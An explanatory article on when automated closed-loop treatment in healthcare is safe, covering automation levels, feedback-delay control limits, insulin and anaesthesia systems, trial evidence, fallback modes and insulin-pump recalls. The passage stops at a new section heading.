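# Sense-analyse-act-learn loops in healthcare: when an automated intervention loop is safe

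## The four stages of the loop and the degrees of automation

In a sense-analyse-act-learn loop, a system measures a patient, works out what the measurement means, intervenes, and uses the result to improve later decisions. Clinicians have always worked roughly like this. A nurse takes a blood pressure, judges it low, adjusts a drip and remembers next time how the patient responded. Software that does some or all of this work is newer. A few devices, such as pumps that deliver insulin based on glucose sensor readings, already run without a person approving each action, but most clinical software only advises. The practical question is when a hospital, manufacturer or regulator can remove the human approval step without leaving patients worse off.

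### One patient, one algorithm

Blood pressure during surgery is a convenient example because it changes quickly and staff measure it continuously. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists systems that adjust drug infusions in response to measured blood pressure among the examples in its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). Suppose such a system infuses noradrenaline, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, and the anaesthetist has set a target of 70 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The numbers here are invented.

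Sensing turns the state of the body into data. A line in the patient's artery gives a mean pressure of 60. Analysing turns the data into a judgement about the patient: the pressure is 10 below target, and the reading looks genuine. Acting changes the treatment. The software raises the infusion by 0.002 micrograms per kilogram per minute for every mmHg of shortfall, so the rate goes from 0.05 to 0.07. The next reading is 66, and the same rule adds 0.008. The one after that is 71, slightly too high, and the rule takes off 0.002. In symbols,

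new rate = old rate + *k* × (target − measured pressure),

with *k* = 0.002. A rule of this kind, which gives an action for each state of the patient, is a *policy*.

Learning changes the policy. The manufacturer collects the records of 2,000 operations and finds that pressure overshoots the target twice as often in patients over 75 as in younger patients. Its engineers halve *k* for the older group, test the change and release a new version. An 80-year-old with a pressure of 60 now gets an increase of 0.01 instead of 0.02.

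None of the first three stages changed *k*. There are two loops here. The *control loop* changes one patient's infusion rate over minutes or hours while the policy stays fixed. The *learning loop* changes the policy over weeks or years, based on the outcomes of many patients. A manufacturer can automate either loop and leave the other to people. The FDA's definition of a closed-loop device requires a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator (the part that delivers the drug or the energy), so a device whose policy never changes could meet it. The agency made no recommendations on machine learning in the guidance and asked manufacturers to discuss such designs with it directly. Conversely, software could retrain itself every night on new records while a doctor makes every treatment decision.

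People often confuse automated control with automated learning. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, highlights a randomised trial in which an algorithm controls the dose of a sedative during surgical abortion, with no anaesthetist taking part in the dosing decisions. The algorithm comes from reinforcement learning, a method that finds a policy by trial and error, and Rokach describes the policy as one that keeps adapting to patient feedback. Reinforcement learning does not require this, because developers can train a policy and lock it before the first patient arrives. The trial would then test a closed control loop without automated learning. The two designs need quite different safeguards, and readers cannot tell from the term "reinforcement learning" which one is in use.

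### Relatives of the loop

Several fields describe similar cycles. The nearest in medicine is the *learning health system*, which the US Institute of Medicine defined as one where "science, informatics, incentives, and culture are aligned for continuous improvement and innovation". *Learning Healthcare Systems*, an introduction from Britain's health-data research institute, HDR UK, describes a version of the cycle by Charles Friedman of the University of Michigan. People assemble data, analyse them and interpret the findings, then feed the findings back and change practice. The cycle can run in a single department that tracks its own patients or across a national network with millions of records. In *Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI*, Curcin, Delaney and colleagues expect a mature system to run many such loops at once, for different conditions, on shared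 data and technology. They concede that many institutions have built only parts of this.

A learning health system is a learning loop in which people carry out most of the actions. For example, a committee rewrites a protocol, and several hundred clinicians may or may not follow it. HDR UK reports Paul Wallace's view that technology has opened up the inward side of the loop, where data is collected and analysed, while the outward side, where practice changes, remains an enormous problem of psychology, communication and policy. Software that acts by itself avoids much of that problem because a new version changes behaviour on every device that installs it, but this also spreads a mistaken lesson just as fast.

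The *plan-do-study-act* cycle of quality improvement is smaller and older. A team plans a change, tries it on a small scale, studies the results, and then adopts, alters or drops it. HDR UK counts the cycle among the methods that can support a learning health system. Its last step, "act", means deciding how a ward will work from now on, whereas acting in the loop discussed here means treating one patient.

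Engineers of self-managing software use a third version, *monitor-analyse-plan-execute*. For example, a supervising program monitors a website's response time, diagnoses an overload, plans to add a server and adds it. The stages match those of the control loop almost one for one, except that planning is separate from execution. Mistakes are easier to undo in software than in healthcare, because engineers can usually return software to an earlier state, while a dose can't be taken back once it has been given.

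### Degrees of automation

A single device can automate some parts of its work more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They argued that designers can automate each of these to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The first two correspond to sensing and analysing, and the last two together make up acting. Their list does not include learning, which is another reason to consider it separately.

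The acting stage matters most for safety because that is where software affects the patient. Five degrees of automation are enough to describe this stage, and the noradrenaline infusion can illustrate all of them.

1. Information. The monitor displays a pressure of 60 and sounds an alarm. The anaesthetist works out what to do.
2. Recommendation. The screen also proposes a rate of 0.07, and the anaesthetist sets the pump by hand.
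3. Action after approval. The software prepares the change, and the pump makes it once somebody presses a button.
4. Action unless vetoed. The screen gives thirty seconds' notice, and the pump then makes the change unless somebody cancels it.
5. Action without review. The pump makes the change at once. Staff can still stop the device, but nobody looks at each adjustment.

A system at any of the first three degrees is an *advisory system*, in which a person must carry out or approve what the system recommends. A system at the fourth or fifth degree is a *closed loop*, which acts on its own measurements without anyone approving each action. The line falls between approval and veto because a system that needs approval does not act when nobody responds, whereas one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. The difference may be slight when an attentive anaesthetist is at the bedside, but if the anaesthetist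 is on the telephone, the second system is in effect acting without review. The degree of automation therefore depends on staffing as well as software.

Aviation has clearly defined levels of automation, but medicine has no standard ones, as *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) points out. The proposed medical scales conflict, so a buyer can learn very little from the label "Level 2" alone. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses it for recommendations that the clinician must explicitly approve. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for software that coordinates tasks such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility, uses it for software that carries out certain low-risk administrative actions by itself. Rokach uses it for advisory systems, but also for a configuration in which the output triggers a clinical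 action with no mandatory human review. He also ranks alerts above recommendations, because his scale measures how deeply software is embedded in the clinical workflow as well as how independently it acts.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends replacing the single label with separate accounts of what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. The table below is a more modest version of this idea, with separate columns for acting and learning.

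| Example | Degree of automation in acting | How the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, which warns staff of a possible life-threatening response to infection | Information, or recommendation if the alert proposes a treatment | People retrain the model and release a new version |
| Automated insulin delivery | Action without review for routine adjustments | Mostly through new versions from the manufacturer |
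| Adaptive text-message programme, which chooses messages meant to encourage healthy behaviour | Action without review | The software updates itself from recipients' responses |
| Software that renews prescriptions | Action after approval at first, with action without review planned | People revise the software between versions |

The last row needs two entries because the degree of automation can change while a product is in use. When Utah began to let software from the start-up Doctronic renew routine prescriptions, doctors were supposed to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and later ones were to go through without them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Five months into the pilot, a physician was still reviewing every recommendation, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*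 reported. *ClinGuard* instead includes a "circuit breaker" that lowers the software's autonomy and sends the remaining tasks to people when near-misses or delays accumulate, or when the pattern of human agreement with the software becomes abnormal.

### How much already runs without approval

In *Data-driven healthcare*, Grossglauser and Saner (2014) gave three examples in which they expected technology to take decisions with little or no human intervention. Progress since then has been mostly in a few fields. Rokach identified 8,532 trials of AI on the ClinicalTrials.gov register up to the end of April 2026 and classed 184 of them, about 2%, as semi-autonomous or closed-loop. Of those, 125 concerned the control of blood glucose, ten concerned anaesthesia and sedation, and most of the rest concerned breathing, blood pressure or nerve stimulation. Rokach explains that these fields have a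 stable physiological signal that can serve as continuous feedback. That seems right as far as it goes, because few things in medicine show within minutes or hours whether the last action worked, as a pressure or a glucose level does.

The exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern, because Rokach used language models to sort the trials and some of the results conflict. For example, a passage on medical specialties reports only three closed-loop systems in endocrinology, the specialty that treats diabetes. The overall pattern also fits an earlier British survey, the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), which found that clinical AI typically supported a clinician's decision and ran on a model that its developers had locked before use.

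In the same survey, the Centre went further, claiming that no healthcare system was yet operating autonomously in complex environments, although the FDA's guidance of that year listed automatic insulin delivery among its examples. The contradiction is mostly a matter of terminology. The Centre reserved "autonomous" for systems that make informed decisions in complicated surroundings, and it excluded home care from its survey. An insulin pump that applies a fixed policy to one signal is automated but not autonomous in the Centre's sense. It is still a closed loop, and a wrong dose is just as harmful whether the pump is called automated or autonomous.

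### What "safe to automate" means

From here on, a loop is called *safe to automate* if its expected harm to patients is no greater than that of the realistic alternative, and if people or safeguards find and stop errors before they accumulate.

Expected harm is the probability of each thing that can go wrong multiplied by its severity, added together. Suppose that when staff adjust noradrenaline by hand, 40 in every 1,000 patients suffer a harmful spell of low pressure. With the closed loop, only 25 do, but the software drives the pressure dangerously high in 5 others, which never happens with manual adjustment. If a spell of high pressure is twice as bad as a spell of low pressure, the loop's expected harm is 25 + (5 × 2) = 35, which is lower than the 40 for manual adjustment. If it is four times as bad, the loop's expected harm is 45, which is higher. The data are the same in both cases,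 so the result depends on someone's judgement of how the harms compare, which can't be settled by engineering.

The second condition is there because software repeats its mistakes. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets one in 200 wrong, always through the same faulty rule. It makes 5 errors a day, which adds up to 20 if somebody notices the fault after four days and 900 if it takes six months. A group of doctors with the same error rate would make many different kinds of mistakes, and colleagues and pharmacists would catch some of them. Testing before release can estimate the average harm from faults that testers think to look for, but it offers little protection against a fault that nobody imagined. The number of patients such a fault affects depends on how quickly someone discovers it.

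Closed-loop devices should be compared with ordinary care, which has its own errors and delays, because no device or clinician could match perfect care. The comparison should include both the possible benefits and the hazards that the FDA lists for these devices. The benefits include fewer under- and overdoses and treatment in situations that move too fast for manual control. The hazards include flawed algorithms, workings that users cannot see, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Ordinary care also varies by setting. A patient in an operating theatre has an anaesthetist within arm's reach, while a person with diabetes may have nobody to help at three in the morning.

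A fair objection to this standard is that it is least demanding where care is worst. An understaffed hospital could accept a loop that a well-staffed one would reject, and might then be under less pressure to hire. Its patients would still be no worse off on the day the loop went live, so the objection does not overturn the definition, but it is a good reason to repeat the comparison when ordinary care improves. A loop that helps most adults but harms frail patients may also pass on average, so the comparison has to hold within each group of patients that could plausibly respond differently.

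If a hospital already uses an advisory version of the same software, that version is the realistic alternative to the closed loop. This makes the test stricter and more informative, because the closed loop must do no worse than the same algorithm with a person approving each step. That person catches some errors, adds some delay, and may approve steps without checking them on a busy night. The result also holds only for the conditions in which the two were compared. The National Engineering Policy Centre calls these limits a *safety envelope*, a defined boundary for safe operation with human oversight at critical points. For the noradrenaline loop, the envelope might be adults under general anaesthesia, with a working arterial line and an infusion rate below a fixed ceiling. The anaesthetist would control the infusion for a child, or for an adult who needs a higher rate.

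## Delay between an action and its effect

The noradrenaline rule worked because each new reading showed the effect of the last change in the infusion. If the drug had taken one reading longer to act, the software would have found the pressure still at 60 and raised the rate by another 0.02, repeating the same correction. Both adjustments would have followed the rule, but the pressure would have gone well past its target. The *feedback delay* is the time from an action until a measurement can show its effect. It limits how strongly a control loop can react without doing harm.

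### How a correct rule overshoots

A small model shows the problem. Let *x*(*t*) be the patient's deviation from target at step *t*. At every step the controller orders a correction equal to a fraction *k* of the deviation it measures, and that correction arrives *d* steps late:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t*−*d*).

With no delay and *k* = 1, a deviation of 100 disappears in one step. If *d* = 1 instead and the first two readings are both 100, the next readings are 0, −100, −100, 0, 100 and 100, and this cycle repeats forever. The first correction was enough to bring the patient to target, but the controller ordered a second, unnecessary one while the reading was still 100, which took the patient 100 below target.

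A weaker correction solves the problem. With *k* = 0.25, the readings after the first two are 75, 50, 31.25 and 18.75, and the deviation shrinks towards zero without crossing the target. With *k* = 0.5, they are 50, 0, −25, −25, −12.5 and 0. This loop also settles, but it first takes the patient 25 below target, which may be dangerous if low values are the harmful ones. Above *k* = 1, each swing is larger than the last.

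The general limit lies where swings neither grow nor shrink. Suppose *x* swings steadily and moves through an angle ω of its cycle at each step. The step-to-step change then has 2·sin(ω/2) times the amplitude of the swing itself, so *k* must equal 2·sin(ω/2). The change must also line up in time with the delayed correction, which first happens at ω = π/(2*d*+1). The loop therefore settles only if

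0 < *k* < 2·sin(π / (2(2*d*+1))).

| Delay in steps (*d*) | The loop settles if *k* is below | The loop never overshoots if *k* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The last row would apply to a controller that acts every five minutes with a drug that takes about an hour to work. To never overshoot, the loop must limit each correction to about 3% of the deviation. Acting more often does not help, because more steps then fit into the same one-hour delay.

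One alternative is to wait for each correction to take effect before ordering another, but the patient then goes an hour without any response to new events. The other is to keep a record of corrections that have not yet taken effect and subtract them from the next one. If the record is perfect, the loop behaves as if it had no delay. In the example with *d* = 1 and *k* = 1, the controller orders 100 at the first reading. At the second, it still measures 100, subtracts the 100 already ordered and orders nothing. The deviation then falls to 0 and stays there.

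The account depends on an accurate estimate of what each dose will do. If the patient is twice as sensitive as the controller assumes, the first order lowers the reading by 200, and the patient ends up 100 below target. The model would then correct upwards, but an insulin pump can only stop delivering insulin, not remove what it has already delivered.

### How automated insulin delivery handles the delay

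Automated insulin delivery links a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump, with delays in both sensing and insulin action. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, where the level lags blood glucose by a few minutes. The pump also delivers insulin under the skin, and the insulin takes time to reach the blood. Rapid-acting insulin commonly has its strongest effect after about an hour and keeps working for several hours. Meanwhile, some systems can adjust delivery and give a correction dose every five minutes, according to a product announcement from the pump manufacturer MiniMed (2026).

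Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user's glucose is 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. The full correction is (180 − 110) / 50 = 1.4 units. If glucose stayed near 180 for six readings and the pump gave the full correction each time, it would deliver 8.4 units in under half an hour. That is enough to lower glucose by 420 mg/dL, more than twice the user's actual level.

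The algorithm therefore estimates the *insulin on board*, the insulin from earlier doses that is still active. If one unit remains, the pump gives 0.4 units instead of 1.4. This is like the model's record of pending corrections, except that insulin acts gradually, so the algorithm has to estimate how much of each dose has worn off.

Next, the algorithm predicts future glucose levels. Tandem's Control-IQ+ predicts them 30 minutes ahead, according to Singh in *Tandem Mobi Becomes Only Insulin Pump Offering Both Tubed and Tubeless Wear*. Other systems use *model predictive control*. The software simulates the effect of several possible dose sequences over the coming hours, picks the one with the best predicted result, delivers only its first dose and repeats the calculation at the next reading. A prediction error then affects a few minutes of insulin before new data can correct it.

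A cap on automatic insulin delivery limits the harm from errors that the prediction misses, such as an inaccurate sensor reading or a wrong estimate of the user's sensitivity to insulin. The cap also limits how fast the system can bring down high glucose, so manufacturers have to weigh the risk of too much insulin against the risk of prolonged high glucose. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pumps, reported in June 2026 that its next algorithm responds better to high glucose by delivering up to 50% more automated insulin.

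The pump stops delivering insulin before a predicted low. If glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, in fifteen minutes. Stopping only then would be too late because insulin already under the skin would push glucose lower. Even an early stop only withholds future insulin, so the user may still have to eat sugar. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of suspension as an earlier stage of automation. Devices that also add insulin when glucose is high came later.

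### Why most systems still ask about meals

Carbohydrate can raise glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it. If the user announces a meal before eating, the pump can deliver a *bolus*, a single larger dose, in time to counter the rise. Without the announcement, the system must first detect the meal from the glucose readings, and the insulin then takes time to work.

Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals. The algorithms typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. At the median, they detected 88% of meals, and 93% of their detections were real meals. These medians come from varied studies, many of them simulations, but they imply six or seven false detections per 100 meals, or roughly one every five days at three meals a day. A system that responded to each with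 a full meal dose would give insulin for food that nobody ate. In one simulation that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, an algorithm that took 40 minutes to detect meals kept glucose in range for less time than a system with announced meals. In another, an algorithm with better detection and few false alarms outperformed announced meals.

Most commercial systems are therefore *hybrid closed loops*. They adjust background insulin and give some corrections without approval, while the user announces meals and often exercise. Lal and colleagues explain that some people use "fully closed loop" for a system without meal announcements, others for one that needs no user input, and others only for one that no human helps operate or oversee. In *Diabetes Dialogue* in October, Isaacs (2026) introduced a new consensus framework on what such systems must achieve, and noted that automated systems still relied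 on meal and exercise announcements.

At least one commercial system is now an exception. CamDiab announced in January, in *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026), that a notified body, an organisation that assesses devices against European rules, had approved its algorithm for use without carbohydrate counting or mealtime doses. mylife Diabetes Care, which sells the system, launched the feature, CamAPS Liberty, in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on 1 September. Users can switch it on and off, with no built-in time limit. Hillis (2026) writes in *CamAPS Liberty*, an article for the charity Breakthrough T1D UK, that nobody has studied it in pregnancy or in children under 13, and that constant use would need more trial data.

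Exercise remains a problem even when users no longer have to announce meals. Physical activity can make the body more sensitive to insulin, and if a user goes for a run an hour after a meal, the system has already delivered the insulin for that meal. Lal and colleagues warn that people who rarely have to tell the system anything may forget to announce exercise, or may exercise less because announcing it is extra work. Some experimental systems add glucagon, a hormone that lets the controller raise glucose, which it can't do with insulin alone.

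### Trials with announced meals

These trials all report *time in range*, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Ten percentage points equal 2.4 hours a day.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 168 people aged 14 or older in a 2:1 ratio to the Control-IQ closed loop or to a pump and sensor without automatic adjustment. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% in the control group, according to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*. The closed-loop group also spent less time with low glucose than the control group, and everyone completed the study. UVA Health's *FDA Approves UVA-Developed Artificial Pancreas* reports no severe lows in either group. One closed-loop user developed diabetic ketoacidosis,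 a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin, because of a problem with the equipment that carries insulin from the pump.

A trial of this size can measure average glucose well but provides little information about rare events. About 112 people used the closed loop. With no severe lows among that many, the true risk over six months could still be nearly 3%.

The benefit for low glucose is also smaller and less certain than the benefit for time in range. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis of seven randomised trials, found 11.75 percentage points more time in range. Time spent low during the day fell by 0.22 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.50 to a rise of 0.06. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* found that about 1% of readings were below 70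 mg/dL among more than 9,000 users. That analysis covered people with twelve consecutive months of use, so it probably left out many who had stopped using the system.

A cautious algorithm can still benefit patients. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested a controller that its developers had made less aggressive, which corresponds loosely to a smaller *k*. In a randomised crossover trial, 36 adults with type 1 diabetes used the controller for 12 days and a sensor and pump without automation for another 12. Time in range was 69% with the controller and 61% without it, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with it and 3.5% without. The trial did not compare the controller with the more aggressive version, so how much benefit the caution removed is unknown.

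*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 319 adults who used insulin. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. For 13 weeks, a randomly assigned two-thirds of participants used automated delivery and the rest kept their existing method. Both groups had glucose sensors. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The primary outcome, glycated haemoglobin, is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with automation and 0.3 without it. Sensor-measured lows were infrequent in both groups. One person in the automated group had a severe low, which was resolved with carbohydrate by mouth, according to HCPLive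 (2025).

Lau and Senior (2025), in *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events*, note that the automated group had more non-serious adverse events, mostly high glucose from problems with infusion sets (the tubing and needle that carry insulin into the body). They add that people who took fixed mealtime doses benefited about as much as those who adjusted their doses to the carbohydrate in each meal. A rough meal announcement may therefore be good enough for this group, because the controller can correct much of the remaining error. Tandem, which makes the system, funded the trial.

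### Trials without meal announcements

CLOSE-IT comes closest to testing the removal of a human step, because both groups used the same open-source algorithm. Lal and colleagues report that adults with type 1 diabetes announced meals for 12 weeks and were then randomised to stop or continue for another 12. At the end, glucose was in the target range 66% of the time without announcements and 69% with them. The adjusted difference was −2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to 1.7), which met the trial's criterion for showing that the unannounced version was not unacceptably worse. The interval still allows for a loss of about an hour and a half in range per day. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. Lal and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the project behind the algorithm, called these results preliminary. Hillis describes the results published in 2026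 as similar.

An earlier study, Pancreas4ALL, compared three ways of using a version of the same algorithm, for three days each, in 16 adolescents at a residential camp. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% whether they entered carbohydrate amounts, announced meals roughly or announced nothing. Lal and colleagues report no serious adverse events, but three days at a camp is not a demanding test.

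Other trials changed more than the announcement, so they don't isolate its effect. In the CLEAR trial, whose design is described in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, 24 adolescents with above-target glucose spent eight weeks on a fully closed loop and eight weeks on their usual pump with a sensor. According to Hillis, time in range was better with the closed loop. The usual pump had no automation, so this result shows that automation without announcements can beat manual control, but not whether adding announcements would have improved time in range further.

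Manufacturers are testing similar systems. In Insulet's STRIVE study, 132 people used the company's new and existing algorithms for four weeks each, in random order. Among participants with type 1 diabetes aged 14 or older, time in range was 77% with the new algorithm and 73% with the old one, and the company reported no ketoacidosis or severe lows. All participants then entered a phase with the goal of three or fewer boluses a day. This phase had no parallel control group, and participants could still bolus for three meals a day. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviewed a feasibility trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm, in which 24 adults went through three phases of three weeks each. The early data suggest that the algorithm may hold glucose targets without meal announcements, but the trial was too small to show how often severe lows would occur.

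The evidence is therefore much stronger for automating corrections between meals than for removing the meal announcement. Removing it appears to worsen glucose control only slightly, on average, in adults like those in CLOSE-IT, but there is hardly any evidence about the effect in pregnant women and young children.

### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Anaesthesia has a much shorter delay. The FDA's guidance lists two kinds of system. One adjusts an inhaled anaesthetic according to its concentration in the patient's breath. The other adjusts an infused drug according to the brain's electrical activity, which is a closer measure of the drug's effect.

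In the second kind, a monitor typically reduces the brain signal to a number between 0 and 100, where high values mean the patient is awake. Anaesthetists often aim for 40 to 60. Suppose the number rises to 70, the controller increases the infusion, and the change takes two minutes to show. A controller that acts once a minute has a delay of two steps, so the model's limit on *k* is 0.62, compared with 0.13 for the insulin controller with its delay of twelve steps. The anaesthesia controller can therefore make much larger corrections and the reading will still settle. An error in its estimate of the patient's sensitivity also shows up within minutes.

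Errors are also easier to reverse, at least while an anaesthetist is there. If the anaesthesia becomes too deep, the anaesthetist can stop the infusion and support breathing and blood pressure until the drug wears off. A surgical incision disturbs the loop much as a meal disturbs an insulin loop. The anaesthetist can deepen the anaesthesia just before the surgeon cuts, in the same way that a patient can announce a meal before eating.

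However, an anaesthetist is still needed even when feedback is quick. Too much sedative can stop a patient's breathing within minutes, faster than help might arrive from another room. An insulin overdose usually develops more slowly, so an alarm has time to wake the user or a relative. A result from an operating theatre with an anaesthetist present therefore can't justify using the same controller without one. There is also much less research than for glucose control, according to Rokach's trial counts.

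### Why these loops are manageable, and what their readings leave out

Both loops control something that a sensor measures at least every few minutes, and both use drugs whose effects are fairly well known: more insulin lowers glucose, and more anaesthetic deepens anaesthesia. The size of the effect varies between people and from day to day, but a cautious controller can tolerate some error. In the model with a delay of twelve steps, a controller with *k* = 0.02 does not overshoot until the patient becomes almost 50% more sensitive, and the swings still die away until sensitivity has increased sixfold.

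The doses are also small and frequent, so the controller can correct a bad decision before it does much harm. A drug for depression has none of these advantages. It may take weeks to work, and a faster computer would not shorten that delay. Patients and doctors judge its effect partly by questionnaire, and the same dose helps some people and not others.

Even a well-controlled reading is only a substitute for the outcomes patients care about. People with diabetes want to avoid blindness, kidney failure and early death, and more time in range matters mainly because it should make these less likely. Post, a physician who commented on the trial by Kudva and colleagues, called its glucose improvements impressive but noted that it did not include clinical outcomes. The trial lasted thirteen weeks, which would have been too short to show them.

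Sensor error is also hard to detect when the same readings drive the controller and supply the trial's main result. If the sensor consistently read 20 mg/dL too high, the controller would hold the displayed glucose near the target while the patient's true glucose was 20 mg/dL lower, and the reported time in range could still be excellent. Glycated haemoglobin is a useful check because it is measured from a blood sample. It improved in the trial by Kudva and colleagues, so sensor error is unlikely to explain the benefit. But it reflects average glucose and doesn't measure how often glucose fell dangerously low.

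A controller can also improve the variable it controls while something outside the loop gets worse. Lau and Senior report that people in the automated group gained 2.4 kilograms on average, against 0.9 in the control group, even though they used less insulin in total. They suggest that users may have relaxed their diets or lost fewer calories as glucose in the urine. The extra weight may be acceptable in return for better glucose control, but the pump doesn't measure weight and so can't take that trade-off into account. Someone has to follow patients for years after release to find out whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

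## Faults, fallback and what counts as a safe state

A well-tuned controller can still harm a patient if the sensor misreads, the tubing leaks or the software crashes. A *fault* is any condition in which part of the system does not work as its designers intended, and *detection* is the moment when the device or a person identifies the fault. *Fallback mode* is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control, a definition that the FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices takes from the international standard IEC 60601-1-10. A *safe state* is one in which the patient can remain without serious harm until somebody restores treatment.

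A fallback mode that stops delivering a drug may be unsafe, because a patient who depends on the drug may not be able to wait for the fault to be fixed. For many other machines, the fallback mode is a safe state. For example, a lift with a faulty door sensor stops, and the passengers wait.

### When stopping is safe

Let *D* be the time from the start of a fault until something detects it, *R* the time from then until a person has restored treatment, and *T* the time the patient can go without treatment before serious harm begins. Stopping is safe only if

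*D* + *R* < *T*.

*T* varies widely. A programme of text messages can stop for weeks, and software that renews prescriptions can stop until the patient's tablets run out. If a noradrenaline infusion stops, blood pressure can fall within minutes, so holding the last rate and calling the anaesthetist is usually better than stopping. Holding the rate works only for a short time, because the patient's needs change.

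Insulin is a hard case because too much can kill within hours, and a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none develops ketoacidosis. Pump users have little in reserve because their pumps normally supply only rapid-acting insulin. Suppose, for illustration, that a user can safely go six hours after delivery stops. If the pump stops at 11 p.m. and the alarm wakes the user, who injects insulin twenty minutes later, the fault does no harm. If the user sleeps until 7 a.m., the gap is eight hours, two hours over the limit. If a fault takes five hours to detect, even a user who is awake has only one hour left to deal with it.

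The best fallback also depends on which part has failed. If the sensor fails but the pump still works, one option the FDA gives as an example is to keep delivering the drug at a predetermined level and notify the user. For insulin, this would be the background rate programmed into the pump. That rate may be too high after exercise or too low after a meal, but it gives the user time to respond. If the pump fails, the user needs an insulin pen or a syringe.

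Returning to automatic control also carries a risk. Suppose a user injects 2 units of insulin by hand during an outage, and the controller restarts at a glucose reading of 200 mg/dL. With the earlier target of 110 mg/dL and a fall of 50 mg/dL per unit, it would order another 1.8 units, although the 2 units already injected were enough. The FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt users to enter any treatment they gave during the outage.

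### When a wrong input becomes a dose

Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes Control-IQ+, says the system acts on its predictions every five minutes. A wrong glucose reading can therefore quickly lead it to deliver insulin without anyone checking the reading.

In August 2025, Tandem began recalling two insulin pumps, the t:slim X2 and the Mobi. A software defect could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose in pumps that used Dexcom's G7 glucose sensor, and the extra insulin could cause low glucose. The recall covered 122,958 units, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), a copy of the FDA's enforcement record. The FDA put the recall in Class II, the middle of its three classes. In its stated reason for the recall, Tandem did not specify whether the pump received a wrong value from the sensor or mishandled a correct one.

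The mechanism is clearer in a defect from earlier that year, which the FDA describes in *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). When the connection to the sensor lapsed, version 7.9 of the pump software estimated the glucose trend across the gap. It got the trend wrong if the reading at the start or end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL, and the pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The threshold may be a clue to the cause, because 255 is the largest number that eight bits can hold, but the FDA gives the cause only as a software design change.

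Suppose a user's glucose is 260 mg/dL before a fifteen-minute gap and 245 after it. It is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, so the predicted value 30 minutes ahead is 215. If the software wrongly treated glucose as rising at the same rate, it would predict 275. The full correction would then be 3.3 units of insulin instead of 2.1, and the extra 1.2 units would take the user to 50 mg/dL instead of 110.

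Tandem phoned the affected customers and later told them by email to turn off Control-IQ+, which left the pump delivering insulin at its programmed rates. Users had to switch to this fallback by hand because the software could not detect the error. The recall covered only 85 Mobi pumps and, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1519-2025 Class I Ongoing* (2025), 63 t:slim X2 pumps. The FDA still put it in Class I, its most serious category, because a recall's class reflects how badly a fault could hurt someone, however few people have the device.

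Sensors can also be wrong while the connection works. In late 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read falsely low, which would make a dosing loop give too little insulin. If the user's glucose is 220 and the sensor shows 80, the controller withholds a correction of 2.2 units and may cut the background insulin as well. The user may also eat sugar to treat a low that does not exist. A falsely high reading makes the loop give too much insulin. If the real value is 90 and the sensor shows 190, the full correction is 1.6 units, enough to take glucose down to 10, which could be fatal.

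A cap on the dose limits the harm when the sensor reads too high, but not when it reads too low and the controller withholds insulin. A minimum dose would endanger users whose glucose really was low. If the controller has withheld insulin for two hours and the reading is still low and flat, either the user needs unusually little insulin, perhaps after exercise, or the sensor is wrong. The controller can't distinguish these cases, but it can prompt the user to do a fingerprick test.

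### When insulin never reaches the body

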